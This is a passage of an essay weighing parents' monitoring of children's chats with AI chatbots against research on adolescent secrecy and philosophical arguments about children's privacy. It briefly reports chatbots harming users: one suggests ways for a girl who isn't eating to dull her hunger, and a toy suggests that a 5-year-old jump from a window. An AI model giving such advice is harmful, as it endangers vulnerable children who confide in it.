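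Parents and experts also disagreed about when to notify parents. Most experts would notify them only in a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, repeated self-harm or a concrete plan. One expert would answer a passing mention of self-harm with a hotline number and notify parents only if it became a pattern, while another thought any mention of suicide should be reported, as it would be in counselling. Many parents also wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters, and one wanted an alert for "even if it's the most minor conversation".

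The two groups came closer to agreeing on what an alert should contain. Both wanted it to explain what had happened and help the parent talk about it. Neither favoured sending a raw transcript, although some parents also wanted to be able to open the logs. One parent suggested an overview of what the chat was about, what became inappropriate and what the software had flagged. A summary like this, sent only when there is a reason, would give parents more than OpenAI's alerts do and much less than Bondu's transcripts.

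The experts were cautious because they expected surveillance to make teenagers less open. One said of a platform that logged everything for parents, "They wouldn't feel safe, because they'd feel like they're just being monitored." This is an adult's prediction, and Yu and colleagues did not interview teenagers to check it. They recruited both the parents and the experts through an online panel and counted anyone with a relevant degree as an expert, including parents. Part of the disagreement may therefore be between parents who have studied psychology and parents who haven't.

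Several parents wanted monitoring to reflect the morals they taught at home, and they objected to characters who treated casual sex as normal. But an expert may find a reply that supports a teenager's same-sex attraction helpful, while a conservative parent may find it harmful. If parents can set the software to report whatever conflicts with their values, its alerts could out a teenager, as the school alerts did. One expert wanted the AI to support the teenager's self-expression without openly contradicting the parents, because contradicting them could put the teenager at risk.

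Some participants proposed a way to involve adults without reporting to them. After an intense conversation, a neutral "lobby" character would ask the teenager how it had felt. Yu and colleagues suggest that the character could also offer to help the teenager talk to a trusted adult without revealing the whole conversation. Lena would decide what to pass on, so this wouldn't reveal a danger she wants to hide, but it could help a teenager who wants to tell someone and doesn't know how to begin. Child protection specialists interviewed for *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) similarly agreed that chatbots should direct young people to trusted human support, and the study warns that a guardian who monitors a child may be the person harming them.

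### What parents notice

Parents' wishes also depend on what they think their children do with chatbots, and many have only a vague idea. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 1,458 American parents of 13- to 17-year-olds, and about half said their teenager used chatbots. In the same project, about one teenager in ten had received emotional support from a chatbot, according to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*. Common Sense Media's figure was higher, at 37%, but it asked more broadly about discussing feelings or personal problems, and asked only children who used AI.

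Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, compared what parents and teenagers write about AI companions on Reddit. They used a language model to find and classify relevant posts from January 2023 to July 2026 in six forums for parents and two for teenagers. Only 139 of the resulting 1,628 posts came from the parents' forums.

| What the post mentions | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
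|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Using AI for romantic or sexual chat | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content, as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence, as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support, as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues think the pattern depends on what a parent can notice. Hours of chatting at night leave signs outside the conversation, and a sexual message stands out when a parent scrolls through a log. A conversation about a quarrel with a friend does neither. Lena's mother might see the light under the door at 23:00, but if she skimmed the transcript for anything shocking, she could easily miss a few lines about Zoe and lunch.

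The parents' responses followed the same pattern. In 39% of their posts, someone restricted access, for example by deleting the app, and in 37% someone supervised, mostly by reading chat logs. Thirty-two percent described talking to the child about rules or risks, and only 3% described using the AI with the child. Berkane and colleagues conclude that parents manage the use they can see rather than the most common use.

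The forum posts fit this explanation but don't prove it. Parents often post because something has gone wrong, and a father who finds sexual messages on his son's phone is more likely to ask strangers for advice than one who finds a chat about homework stress. So the figures could look much the same even if parents saw everything. The figures also count posts, not people, and some of the parents were writing about small children. The model and the human coders agreed only moderately when coding emotional support as a benefit, though coding errors alone probably don't explain a gap between 27% and 5%.

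The comparison still gives parents a reason to talk to their children as well as read the logs. Teenagers raised some risks that the parents' posts did not mention, including chatbots that promote an ideal body shape and the lack of confidentiality when a chatbot acts as a therapist. Logs also become less reliable once a child knows someone reads them. One parent wrote that a daughter was already deleting her chats.

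### Few studies ask teenagers

The interviews about AI chats did not include the people who had those chats. Teenagers supplied the conversations for Yu and colleagues' study, but only adults commented on them, and Driscoll and colleagues name the absence of children's views as a limitation. No published study appears to have given families a working dashboard for AI conversations and then measured what changed.

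Older studies hint at how teenagers would view monitoring of their chatbot conversations. In a 2018 study by Kim and others (described by Berkane and colleagues), teenagers expected a conversational agent to be a good listener because it had no emotions, and to keep their secrets because it stood outside their social world. In 2014, Cranor and others found that parents thought no digital possession should be exempt from monitoring, while teenagers strongly defended the privacy of their text messages (recounted by Yu and colleagues). Teenagers who see a chatbot as a confidant, or its chats as private like text messages, will probably consider a transcript for parents a breach of confidence unless someone has clearly told them about it.

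*Safety vs. Surveillance* (Ghosh and others, 2018) analysed children's reviews of parental control apps. According to Yu and colleagues, 76% of the reviews gave one star, and children reported that the apps had damaged their relationship with their parents. The reviews show that some children strongly resent the apps, but not how many, because a child who barely notices the app has little reason to review it. A low rating also doesn't show that the app did harm, since many children dislike harmless limits such as a bedtime.

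Some teenagers want more monitoring. *Do Parents Meet Adolescents' Monitoring Standards?* compared how adolescents thought their parents monitored them with how they thought a "good parent" would. Adolescents whose parents matched the standard told them the most, while those who thought their parents should monitor more told them the least, perhaps because they took the lack of questions as a lack of interest. The study can't confirm this explanation, because adolescents who get on badly with their parents might both tell them less and think less of how they monitor.

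Letting parents and teenagers oversee each other's phones does not remove the imbalance of power between them. Yu and colleagues cite research on families who did this. The parents appreciated the openness, but the teenagers felt uncomfortable monitoring parents they considered less competent with technology.

### Where parents' knowledge comes from

Studies found that parents who knew more about their children's lives, for instance where they went and with whom, tended to have better-behaved children. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists took this as evidence that parents kept children out of trouble by monitoring them. But nearly all the studies had measured "monitoring" by asking how much parents knew, and they didn't show how parents had found out.

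In 2000, Stattin and Kerr surveyed 703 children aged 14 in central Sweden, along with their parents. They compared how much parents learned by asking questions, by setting rules and by listening to what their children volunteered. Parents' knowledge came mainly from what children volunteered. This was true of boys and girls, of children with and without behaviour problems, and in both the parents' and the children's accounts. What children volunteered was also the source most closely linked to low delinquency. Stattin and Kerr concluded that "tracking and surveillance is not the best prescription for parental behavior".

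That conclusion went further than the data allowed. The survey collected data at only one point in time, and a boy who spent Saturday shoplifting has a reason not to describe his day, so children's behaviour may affect how much they tell their parents at least as much as the reverse. It is also hard to separate what parents ask from what children choose to tell. Kiesner, Dishion and Poulin (2009) discuss evidence that monitoring may work indirectly, by leading young people to tell their parents more. If Lena's mother asks about lunch every day and Lena eventually answers, a questionnaire may record the answer as something Lena volunteered.

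Studies that followed children over time have mostly supported the main finding. *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing* reports that what adolescents volunteer is the strongest predictor of parents' knowledge, and that parents' questioning has less effect. Questioning did not protect young people from mental health problems or risky behaviour, and it could make matters worse for those with an adventurous temperament or a poor relationship with their parents. Setting rules, however, did seem to help prevent criminal behaviour. For chatbots, quiet hours are a rule, while reading a transcript is, like questioning, a way for parents to find things out.

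Monitoring may also affect children's behavior even when parents learn nothing from it. Aks, Schwarz‐Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, accept that most of what parents know comes from the child, but object to judging monitoring only by the knowledge it produces. In their example, a parent turns on location tracking but never opens the app, and the teenager may still avoid certain places because the parent could look.

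To test the idea, they looked for studies that measured how much of the link between monitoring and young people's behaviour is explained by what parents know, and found three. Where they could calculate a share, it was between 6% and 34%, which they take as evidence that monitoring works mostly in other ways.

This support is weaker than it sounds. The percentages come from five comparisons in two studies, of 206 and 780 young people. Aks and colleagues could not calculate a share for the largest study, of 3,998 high school students, partly because its results pointed in opposite directions. In that study, among students whose parents knew the same amount, those who were monitored more used more alcohol or drugs. Monitoring could have provoked them, but it is at least as likely that their parents had started checking because they suspected something. The best evidence for a benefit comes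 from the study of 780, which measured monitoring in the autumn of sixth grade, knowledge the following spring and behaviour two years after that. Among students whose parents knew the same amount, more monitoring predicted less substance use but did not clearly predict less delinquency.

A problem like the one in the location example can arise with AI chats. If Lena knows her mother can open the transcript, she may stop asking the chatbot to write her essays, which her mother would welcome. But she may also stop telling it that she isn't eating, and the cleaner transcript would reassure her mother.

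### Does snooping backfire?

The best-known evidence that intrusive monitoring can leave parents knowing less is *I still haven't found what I'm looking for* (Hawk and colleagues, 2013), which followed 497 Dutch adolescents, aged 13 on average at the start, and both of their parents for three years. When adolescents felt that their parents invaded their privacy, both parents reported knowing less about them a year later. The adolescents' growing secrecy helped explain the link for mothers but not for fathers. Hawk told Nautilus in *Parents Shouldn't Spy on Their Kids* that parents who intrude a great deal will end up defeating their own purpose.

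Suppose Lena's mother notices an uneaten lunch in October and starts going through Lena's phone. By the following October, Lena is more unwell and tells her mother almost nothing. A researcher might conclude that the phone searches caused Lena's secrecy, because they came first. But the eating problem could have caused both, by worrying her mother enough to search and giving Lena something to hide. Measuring the same families repeatedly shows which change came first, but it does not rule out a hidden cause present from the start. The influence can also run both ways. Hawk, Keijsers and colleagues (2009) noted in *Mind your own business!!* that a sense of invaded privacy probably provokes arguments, and that arguments may make adolescents feel more invaded.

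Dietvorst, Hiemstra and colleagues (2018), in *Adolescent Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Adolescent Secrecy*, tried to get better evidence of causation by comparing each adolescent's answers at different times. They surveyed 244 pupils at a Dutch school three times, three months apart. The pupils rated statements such as "My parents are always nosing into my business" and reported how much they kept secret.

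A conventional analysis gave the familiar result that pupils who felt more intruded upon were more secretive three months later, but the effect was small (0.11, standardised). Dietvorst and colleagues then separated lasting differences between pupils from changes within each pupil. Pupils who generally felt more intruded upon also tended to keep more secrets, with a strong correlation of 0.65. But when pupils kept more secrets than was usual for them, they felt less intruded upon three months later, with effects of −0.39 and −0.27 over the two intervals. Feeling more intruded upon than usual had no significant effect on their later secrecy.

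Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. These invented scores, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), show how both patterns can exist at once.

| | Feels intruded upon | Keeps secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Lena, October | 2 | 1 |
| Lena, January | 1 | 2 |
| Zoe, October | 4 | 3 |
| Zoe, January | 3 | 4 |

Zoe feels more intruded upon than Lena and keeps more secrets, so comparing the two girls suggests that intrusion and secrecy rise together. But each girl feels less intruded upon in the month when she keeps more secrets. Lena's mother can only change what happens in her own family, so comparing each girl's own months is more relevant to her decision.

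It is unclear why secrecy would reduce the feeling of intrusion. Parents may back off when a child shuts them out, or a child who hides things well may give them less to ask about. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that some secrecy helps adolescents become independent. Their study is small, with only 183 pupils in each of the later rounds, and it could miss effects of snooping that appear within days or only after years. It does not show that snooping is harmless, but it does show that a correlation across families is poor evidence of what will happen within one family.

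Both Dutch studies measured whether adolescents felt invaded, not what their parents did. A mother who reads a diary without being caught would not appear in the results as intrusive, so the studies provide little evidence about monitoring that adolescents never discover. A teenager who has agreed to share her chats may not feel invaded at all, so the way parents introduce a tool could matter as much as how much access it gives them. Whether teenagers feel invaded may also depend on where the family lives. Peng, Hawk and Wang (2023), in *Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Information Management among Chinese Adolescents*, describe a Chinese tradition in which privacy belongs to the family and follows its hierarchy, but they add that young people there now strongly want privacy of their own.

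### What a promise of confidentiality changes

Researchers can't easily assign parents at random to monitor their children, but they can vary what a doctor promises about confidentiality. *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford and colleagues, 1997) reports a randomised trial with 562 students at three suburban high schools in California. Each student listened to a recording of a visit to a doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one version, promised it with conditions in another, and did not mention it in the third. The students then filled in an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor.

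| What the doctor promised | Would return to this doctor | Would disclose sensitive matters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 39% |
| Confidentiality with conditions | 62% | 46.5% for both promises together |
| Complete confidentiality | 72% | 46.5% for both promises together |

Each student heard a randomly chosen recording, so troubled students were as likely to hear one version as another. Apart from random error, the promise itself must therefore have caused the differences. This makes the trial stronger evidence about cause than any of the family studies, although it measured what students said they would do, not what they did.

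A promise of confidentiality had a modest effect on disclosure. Seven or eight more students in every 100 were willing to talk about sex, drugs or their mental health, but more than half were still unwilling. The promise had a larger effect on whether students would return to the doctor, though ten fewer in every 100 would return if the doctor attached conditions to it.

Surveys suggest the worry behind these answers is common. In *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), 58% of 1,295 high school students had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents, and 25% would go without care in some situations if their parents might find out. More recently, *A Matter of Trust* reviewed research on young patients and found that even a brief conversation about confidentiality seems to make them more willing to raise sensitive subjects. Many of these patients did not know exactly what a doctor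 might tell their parents.

ChatGPT's alerts make its confidentiality conditional, like the promise with conditions in the trial. If the trial is a guide, the alerts will put off some teenagers who would have confided in a chatbot that promised complete secrecy. But OpenAI cannot honestly promise that while it sends alerts, so it is more useful to compare ways of explaining the conditions. Ford and colleagues called for research to find wording that makes the limits clear without driving young people away. Chatbot makers could test such wording far more easily than doctors can.

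### When the listener is a chatbot

None of the evidence on disclosure comes from AI chats, and some of it transfers to them better than the rest. Giving parents the full transcript from a toy or chatbot goes further than anything Ford and colleagues tested. Their least private doctor did not mention confidentiality, but no doctor told students that their parents would receive a copy of the conversation. Telling them that could have a much larger effect.

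It is also less clear that a fall in disclosure would be a loss. A doctor who hears that Lena has stopped eating can examine her and arrange treatment, whereas the chatbot in her case suggested two ways to dull the hunger. Monitoring would have helped her if the prospect of a transcript led her to talk to her aunt instead, but if she then talked to nobody, it would have removed the one place where she mentioned the problem. Some of the teenagers in Berkane and colleagues' forums wrote that they had no one else to confide in, and they would lose the most.

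A transcript also changes how a parent finds things out. In older studies such as Stattin and Kerr's, parents knew mainly what their children chose to tell them, and a child who was asked could refuse, lie or give half an answer. That might not hold for a parent who can read everything without the child's cooperation, at least until the child finds out about the monitoring. But it would apply again as soon as Lena opened a second account or moved to another app, because her mother would then depend on Lena to mention it.

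The Dutch and Swedish research is also limited to adolescents, so it gives little reason to withhold a toy's transcript from the parents of a 5-year-old like Sam. It can't settle what Ruth should see either, because Walter isn't becoming more independent of her, as an adolescent would.

For a teenager who is doing reasonably well, the evidence favours an alert that explains the danger, a few rules and regular conversation over routine reading of transcripts. The main support for this is that parents seem to gain little by searching and that, in the one good experiment, privacy made young people more willing to seek help. Proof that reading does harm is a smaller part of the case. The case is weaker for a teenager who already tells her parents nothing, because they can't rely on her to tell them what they need to know.

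A chatbot company could learn more about the effects of monitoring by randomly assigning willing families different levels of access to their teenagers' conversations. After six months, researchers could ask parents what they knew about their teenager's worries, and separately ask the teenagers whether their parents were right. They would also have to ask about other apps and accounts, because a fall in worrying messages could mean that the teenagers were sending them elsewhere.

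## Whether a parent may read a child's conversations

Evidence about how monitoring affects families cannot settle whether a child has a right to keep some conversations from her parents. Lena's mother might learn something useful by reading Lena's chats and still wrong her. Many parents see monitoring as part of their job. *Rethinking Youth Privacy* (Citron and Waldman, 2025) cites a Microsoft survey in which 90% of parents tried to monitor the digital activities of children aged 6 to 12, and 40% tried to monitor those of children aged 13 to 17. Monitoring could mean getting an activity report or checking friend requests, so the survey does not show how many parents read messages.

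### The argument against routine reading

The philosopher Kay Mathiesen argued in 2013 that parents should not monitor their children's internet use, because children have a right to privacy from them. Bagattini (2025), in *Leave them kids alone?*, describes this as a "pro tanto" right, meaning one that always counts but that stronger reasons can outweigh. For Mathiesen, a general worry about online danger is not a strong enough reason. Combined with related work on parental authority, the argument runs as follows:

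1. Children have an interest in privacy now, and an interest in becoming adults who govern their own lives.
2. A parent who reads a child's private exchanges sets back both interests.
3. Parents have authority over a child only where it serves the child.
4. Parents can usually protect a child by less intrusive means.
5. Parents should therefore not routinely read a child's private exchanges.

Reading routinely means reading out of habit, with no particular reason for concern. The argument against routine reading does not apply to a mother who opens one conversation because her daughter has stopped eating.

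### What reading takes from a child

Children look for privacy early. Citron and Waldman collect studies, several from the 1970s, in which two-year-olds retreated to small spaces they treated as their own, and seven-year-olds tried to control what others knew about them. Between 9 and 16, children shut their parents out of bedrooms and bathrooms. A youth advocate told Vermont legislators that as a child she hid her iPad inside a picture book to watch YouTube without her parents finding out.

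Some of the value of privacy is immediate. The legal scholars Dailey and Rosenbury count it among children's interests "in the here and now", and Lena may want somewhere to be sad without having to explain herself at breakfast. Privacy also prepares her for adulthood. The philosopher Jeffrey Reiman, whom Citron and Waldman quote, thought it taught people that they may decide who hears their thoughts. Schoeman's *Adolescent Confidentiality and Family Privacy* (1987) adds that adolescents have to rework their characters, while the people closest to them usually have a fixed view of who they are. If Lena tries out an opinion on a chatbot and her father raises it at dinner, she has to defend it before she has decided whether she believes it.

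This reasoning fits small children badly. A toddler who crawls behind the sofa wants to be alone, but he may not care whether his mother knows what he told his bear. Some young children do mind once an adult explains, like the 6-year-old in Seattle who found his doll's recordings "pretty scary", but few have a settled wish for privacy. Schoeman accepts this difference and argues that a parent needs a much stronger reason to read an older child's diary than a younger child's, because privacy does more for the older child's development and the intrusion does more damage to the relationship. *Privacy for Children* (Shmueli and Blecher-Prigat, 2011) similarly proposes a right to privacy from parents that varies with age and capacity.

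A child's interest in privacy is therefore weak at 5 and strong at 15, and the case against reading his conversations strengthens as he gets older. But even a child who does not care about privacy today may later care what his parents did with the transcript.

### The right to an open future

In 1980 the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that children have a right to an open future. It consists of what he called "rights in trust". *The child's right to an open future* (2013), a paper on circumcision, describes these as rights that children cannot yet exercise. Adults have to keep them intact until the child is old enough to use them. A 5-year-old can't choose a career, for example, but his parents could take that choice away by denying him an education.

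In *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the standard test case, the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, sees the case as an example of what happens when a 15-year-old has no right to decide on her own education.

Parents who publicize a child's life can likewise leave that child with less privacy as an adult. The parents of William James Sidis, a child prodigy born in 1898, told newspapers that he could read at 18 months and speak eight languages at six. As an adult he tried to live unnoticed, until a reporter for *The New Yorker* posed as a friend of a friend and the magazine published an article about his life. In 1940 a federal appeals court rejected his privacy claim because the public was still interested in whether he had fulfilled his early promise. Citron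 and Waldman use the case to show how long the effects of parents' decisions about a child's privacy can last.

The Sidis case is a stronger argument against sharing or keeping a transcript than against reading it. If Sam's parents post a funny exchange with his toy, they take away some of the privacy he may want at 18. They limit his future very little if they read the exchange, correct a bad answer and delete the transcript. Reading can limit an older child's future more directly, because she may stop exploring ideas that she expects her parents to see.

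Feinberg's principle can also support the parent. A child who dies or falls under the control of an abuser loses more of her future than one whose mother read her chats. *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* describes a similar disagreement in genetics, where people invoke the right to an open future to oppose cloning and genetic selection but dispute how those would threaten it. Under the principle, parents deciding whether to read chatbot conversations should consider the adult their child will become, but the principle doesn't determine how much privacy to trade for safety.

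### Whether parents have rights of their own

Parents have a kind of control over their children that adults would not accept from one another. *Special Agents*, a philosophical paper, argues that parental authority would be a form of tyranny without some justification. The usual justification is that this authority benefits the child. *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) ties parents' rights to the child's best interest and concludes that parents have far fewer rights than most people think.

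Schoeman offers a good counterexample to the claim that parents may act only for the child's benefit. A couple, one of them Cherokee, might raise their child among the Cherokee because they want a rich tradition to survive, even if they expect the child to do less well there. Most people would think this legitimate. Parents therefore seem to have some freedom to shape a home around what they value. A religious mother might then argue that she needs to know whether a chatbot is undermining her teaching.

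Schoeman separates two kinds of parental discretion. When parents act to protect a child's welfare, their discretion is "weak", because they must use it for that purpose, and the state may help them enforce it. When they pass on their own ideals, their discretion is "strong", because they choose the purpose themselves. But strong discretion only protects parents from outside interference, and they cannot demand help in imposing their ideals on a child who resists. In his main example, a pregnant 13-year-old wants to see a psychologist, and her parents ask the state to stop her because they find the idea repugnant. Schoeman thinks they have no claim to the state's help unless her welfare requires it.

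The same reasoning is relevant to chatbot companies, although a company is not a state. A company should take seriously a parent's wish to know whether Lena is in danger, but a parent who wants to know whether she has lost her faith has no claim on the company for her private messages. Parents can pass on their values without reading their children's doubts. They can ask Lena what she believes, teach her or take her to church. They can also ask the chatbot moral questions themselves, and keep it out of the house if they dislike its answers.

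Two conservative American policy groups have proposed that states require "full parental access" to minors' social media accounts, including direct messages, according to Citron and Waldman. Citron objects in *Youth Privacy's Constitutional Reckoning* that American parental rights grew out of cases about passing on religious beliefs and are a poor model for children's privacy.

Parents also have their own privacy to protect. An official in Utah warned legislators that children reveal online "who you are as a family", and Lena might well tell a chatbot that her father has lost his job. This gives her parents a reason to discuss what to keep within the family, or to ask her to delete such a message. But reading her other conversations would not undo what she had already disclosed to the company.

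### The duty to prevent grave harm

The strongest objection is that a parent's first duty is to keep the child alive. A father might accept every argument about privacy and growing up and still say he would rather his daughter resent him than die. Few people would disagree if those were the alternatives.

For most families, the benefits of reading everything a teenager writes to a chatbot don't justify the loss of privacy. Suppose 1,000 families do this for a year. Ten of the teenagers are in grave danger, and six of them write about it. Alerts would have reached the parents of four of those six anyway, so reading finds two more and exposes the private thoughts of 990 teenagers who were never in grave danger. Parents could reasonably think that helping two children is worth this. But if two of the six stop writing because they know their parents are reading, the families find only four, the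 same number the alerts would have found.

These figures are invented, and different ones could favour reading. If alerts caught only one of the six, reading would find five more. The case against reading therefore depends partly on how well the less intrusive tools work, and Common Sense Media's tests give reason to doubt ChatGPT's alerts. But the father cannot justify reading by the severity of the harm alone, because a small chance of a terrible outcome would equally justify putting a microphone in his daughter's bedroom.

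General comment No. 25, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's guidance on digital technology, takes a position between these. It says parents' monitoring should be "proportionate" and suited to the child's evolving capacities. The committee warns that careless monitoring may keep a child from contacting a helpline or looking up a sensitive subject. It is stricter about digital surveillance of children in general, which it says should not be routine, indiscriminate or secret, and should use the least intrusive means that will work.

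A parent deciding whether to read a child's conversations could ask four questions. What danger am I worried about? Would reading the conversation help me deal with it? Could I find out by asking my child, testing the chatbot or relying on an alert? If not, what is the least I need to read? A father who has only a vague fear of the internet could not answer the first question, while one whose son has told a friend that he wants to die could quickly answer all four.

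The committee does not say how much danger is enough to override privacy. Bagattini criticises it for this, arguing that it repeats the relevant principles without explaining how to resolve conflicts between them. The committee's standard still shifts the burden of proof to the parent, who has to give a reason for reading the child's conversations.

Taking the chatbot away would also keep the conversations private, but it would limit the child's freedom. That may be the best choice if the product is dangerous. But if Lena has nobody else to talk to, losing the chatbot could hurt her more than letting her mother see one exchange.

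Philosophers also disagree about whether a parent who reads for a good reason has done anything to regret. Harry Brighouse thinks adults should consult children about their wishes but make the decision themselves, based on an honest view of the child's interests. Kalle Grill replies that the reasons for respecting a child's wishes are the same as for respecting an adult's, though they may be weaker. On Grill's view, a mother who rightly reads her daughter's messages still overrides wishes that matter, so she owes her daughter an explanation and should stop as soon as she can. Grill's view seems closer to the truth, because most parents who had to do this would feel they owed the child at least that much.

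### Is a chat like a diary?

Even people who would never read a teenager's diary might feel freer to read her chats with an AI. They could point to three differences between the two.

One difference between a child's chatbot conversations and her texts is that the chatbot conversations involve no second person whose confidence the parent would break. If Lena's mother reads her texts to Zoe, she also reads Zoe's replies, which Zoe meant for Lena. Reading Lena's chatbot conversations intrudes less on other people, though her messages may still contain Zoe's secrets. This difference doesn't reduce the intrusion on Lena.

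Another argument for letting parents read the conversations is that the company already has the text, so Lena can hardly object to her mother seeing it. But people routinely tell one person what they would not tell another. Bagattini draws on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity", which holds that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that suit the setting where someone shared it. A patient who undresses for a doctor has not agreed to undress for her employer. The company's storage of the text creates serious risks, but Lena's mother, unlike the company, can ground her or show disappointment in her. Citron and Waldman cite research in which young people worried mainly about information leaking to people they knew, such as parents and teachers.

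The third difference is that a chatbot is a product, and parents have good reason to check the products their children use. Unlike a diary, a chatbot can tell a child how to dull her hunger. This argument is much stronger than the others, but it mainly supports testing the chatbot, which a parent can do without reading Lena's messages. Reading only the chatbot's replies to her could still reveal much of what she said.

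Reading a child's conversations with a chatbot exposes the child as much as reading her diary would, whatever the parent's purpose. It may expose her more, because the chatbot's follow-up questions can draw out things she would not have written down on her own. In a notebook, Lena might have written one line about lunch and stopped. Because a chatbot can prompt Lena to say more, her mother has more reason to inspect it than a diary, but she needs as good a reason to read Lena's messages as she would to read her diary. If she learns that the chatbot has given Lena dangerous advice, she may ask to see that reply, preferably with Lena beside her.

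### Four children

The cases below are also invented, apart from Sam's toy. Nora, 12, asks a chatbot whether it is normal for one breast to grow before the other. Jonah, 15, asks how people know whether they are gay. His father has said he would not have a gay son in the house. Amira, 16, writes that she has been thinking about killing herself.

The table applies three views to these cases. One gives priority to the child's privacy, as Mathiesen does. Another lets the adult decide based on what best serves the child, as Brighouse does. A third gives parents their own right to direct their child's upbringing and to read whatever helps them do so.

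| Child | Privacy first | Welfare first | Parents' own rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam, 5, talks to his toy | Parents may read, and should tell him | Parents should read some conversations | Parents may read |
| Nora, 12, asks about puberty | Parents should not read | Parents should check the chatbot's answers, not her questions | Parents may read |
| Jonah, 15, questions his sexuality | Parents must not read | Parents must not read, because he could lose his home | Parents may read |
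| Amira, 16, mentions suicide | Someone should tell her parents, who may read what they need to keep her safe | The same, with more reading if her safety requires it | Parents may read everything |

Under all three views, Sam's parents may read his conversations with the toy. His interest in privacy is weak, and he can't tell whether the toy is right when it suggests jumping from a window. The UN committee normally requires that a child know about surveillance, but for very young children it accepts a parent's knowledge instead. His parents should still explain in simple words that they can see what he tells the toy, and remind him now and then, because a 5-year-old will forget. They should not show the funny parts to their friends.

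Nora's question is private but not dangerous. She needs a correct answer, and her mother can check that the chatbot gives one by typing the same question herself. If her mother would rather discuss puberty at home, she can start that conversation without knowing what Nora asked. *Confidential Health Care for Adolescents* (2004) advises clinicians to keep young patients' trust while encouraging them to talk to their parents. A chatbot could do the same by answering Nora and suggesting that she ask her mother too. If Nora wrote that an adult had been touching her, a responsible adult would have to know, because her safety would be at stake. Both messages would be about her body, so a rule that reports every question about bodies would be a poor way to find such cases.

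Jonah's case is the clearest argument against an unlimited parental right to read. Citron and Waldman report that young people have been beaten or thrown out after adults learned about their sexuality from their private online activity. Some schools' alerts have also outed pupils. The UN committee says privacy "may be vital" when a parent is a threat to the child. Jane Bailey, a law professor, told Canadian MPs that young people particularly need privacy from their parents while exploring gender and sexuality, according to openparliament.ca. Some families also monitor and restrict young people, especially women, to protect the family's honour. The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Extreme social control*, which examines such families, found that Danish case law and legal literature had not directly addressed a young person's right to a private life in relation to their parents.

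Jonah's father may sincerely believe he is protecting his son, so advising hostile parents not to read transcripts will not help Jonah. A company cannot reliably identify those parents either. The only dependable protection is to withhold transcripts from the parents of teenagers by default, including the many who would have responded with love. Those parents lose something, but their children can still tell them, while Jonah may have no way to recover if his father finds out. If a 30-year-old man were pressing Jonah to meet him, a safe adult should learn about the man without learning that Jonah might be gay.

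Amira's right to privacy does not require everyone to ignore a threat to her life. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Adolescent confidentiality* says a doctor may break confidentiality when a patient is suicidal. The doctor can make this clear from the start. ACT for Youth's *Who Needs to Know?* gives a typical script, in which the clinician promises confidentiality except where there is abuse or a serious risk of harm. The clinician also promises to talk to the teenager first so that "we would make a plan together". Schoeman would involve the parents unless there is good reason to think that this would harm the child. In that case, Schoeman says, the professional should ask a court to find another guardian until the crisis is over.

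Amira's parents need to know today that she may be suicidal, but they don't need to read six months of her chats. They should stay with her and ask whether she has a plan, has taken anything or has the means to hurt herself. If she can't or won't answer, they may read the recent messages to find out, and they should call for emergency help without waiting to finish reading. They would have no reason to read what she wrote about her boyfriend in March. Once she is safe, they might agree with her on alerts for a few months.

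Age and danger do not explain every difference between cases. Schoeman cites a study in which pediatricians would have granted requests for confidentiality from 87% of hypothetical adolescent patients who wanted contraceptives, but from only 54% of those who reported using illegal drugs. The pediatricians may have thought that drug use was more dangerous or that sex was more private. Parents will disagree about such cases too, so a company can't settle all of them with a list of forbidden subjects.

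### Reading in secret

In all four cases a parent could read openly or covertly. Telling the child does not always make reading acceptable. If Nora's mother announces that she will read every message, Nora knows about it but still has no privacy. Reading secretly can wrong a child even when reading openly would be acceptable.

*How should a parents keep tabs on their kids?* (Sharp, 2013) describes how the technology writer Mathew Ingram put a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, on his daughter's computer and had it email him everything she wrote. When he admitted this to friends, they were shocked. He was presumably trying to protect her, and they might have been less shocked if he had told her he would check her messages.

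The best argument for monitoring a child's conversations secretly is that a child who knows about it can delete messages or move to another app, whereas one who doesn't will carry on as before. She may even keep the benefits of privacy for a time, because she still feels free to explore her thoughts. A parent who was never caught would have done nothing wrong if the only objections to reading were hurt feelings and lost confidence.

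That conclusion is hard to accept, and Bagattini offers a possible explanation. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination, the power to interfere in someone's life at will without having to answer to them. Parents have to interfere in their children's lives, but they can avoid dominating them by acting openly and for good reasons, and by letting them object. A child who doesn't know that her father is reading her conversations can't tell him he has misunderstood a joke, ask him to stop, or point out that he promised to look only in an emergency. She also tells the chatbot things because she believes he isn't reading, and he has let her go on believing it.

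Secrecy creates practical problems for the parent too. Suppose Lena's father secretly reads that she is skipping lunch. If he confronts her and reveals what he did, he may lose her trust when she most needs help. If he invents another reason for asking, or says nothing, he has to deceive her further. If he had told her about the monitoring, he could just ask about lunch.

A parent should read a child's conversations secretly only with a good enough reason to read them at all, and only if telling the child would probably defeat that purpose or put someone in danger. The possibility that she would write less if she knew isn't enough, since it would justify secrecy in almost every home. Lin's master's thesis, *Children's Privacy and the Justification of ICT-based Parental Monitoring* (2019), goes further and requires the child's consent as well as her knowledge. Consent is a good default for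 teenagers, but it can't be an absolute rule, because a suicidal 16-year-old may refuse. Parents should also be wary of treating consent as freely given when the child would lose her phone by refusing.

The parents of a 13-year-old might pass both tests if they have evidence that an adult is arranging to meet her and has told her to delete everything. If they tell her before they look, she may warn him and erase the only record of who he is. They may look first, but should read only what helps them identify him. They should also contact the police, and tell her that they looked as soon as it is safe. Jonah's father could not pass either test, no matter how sincere his concern.

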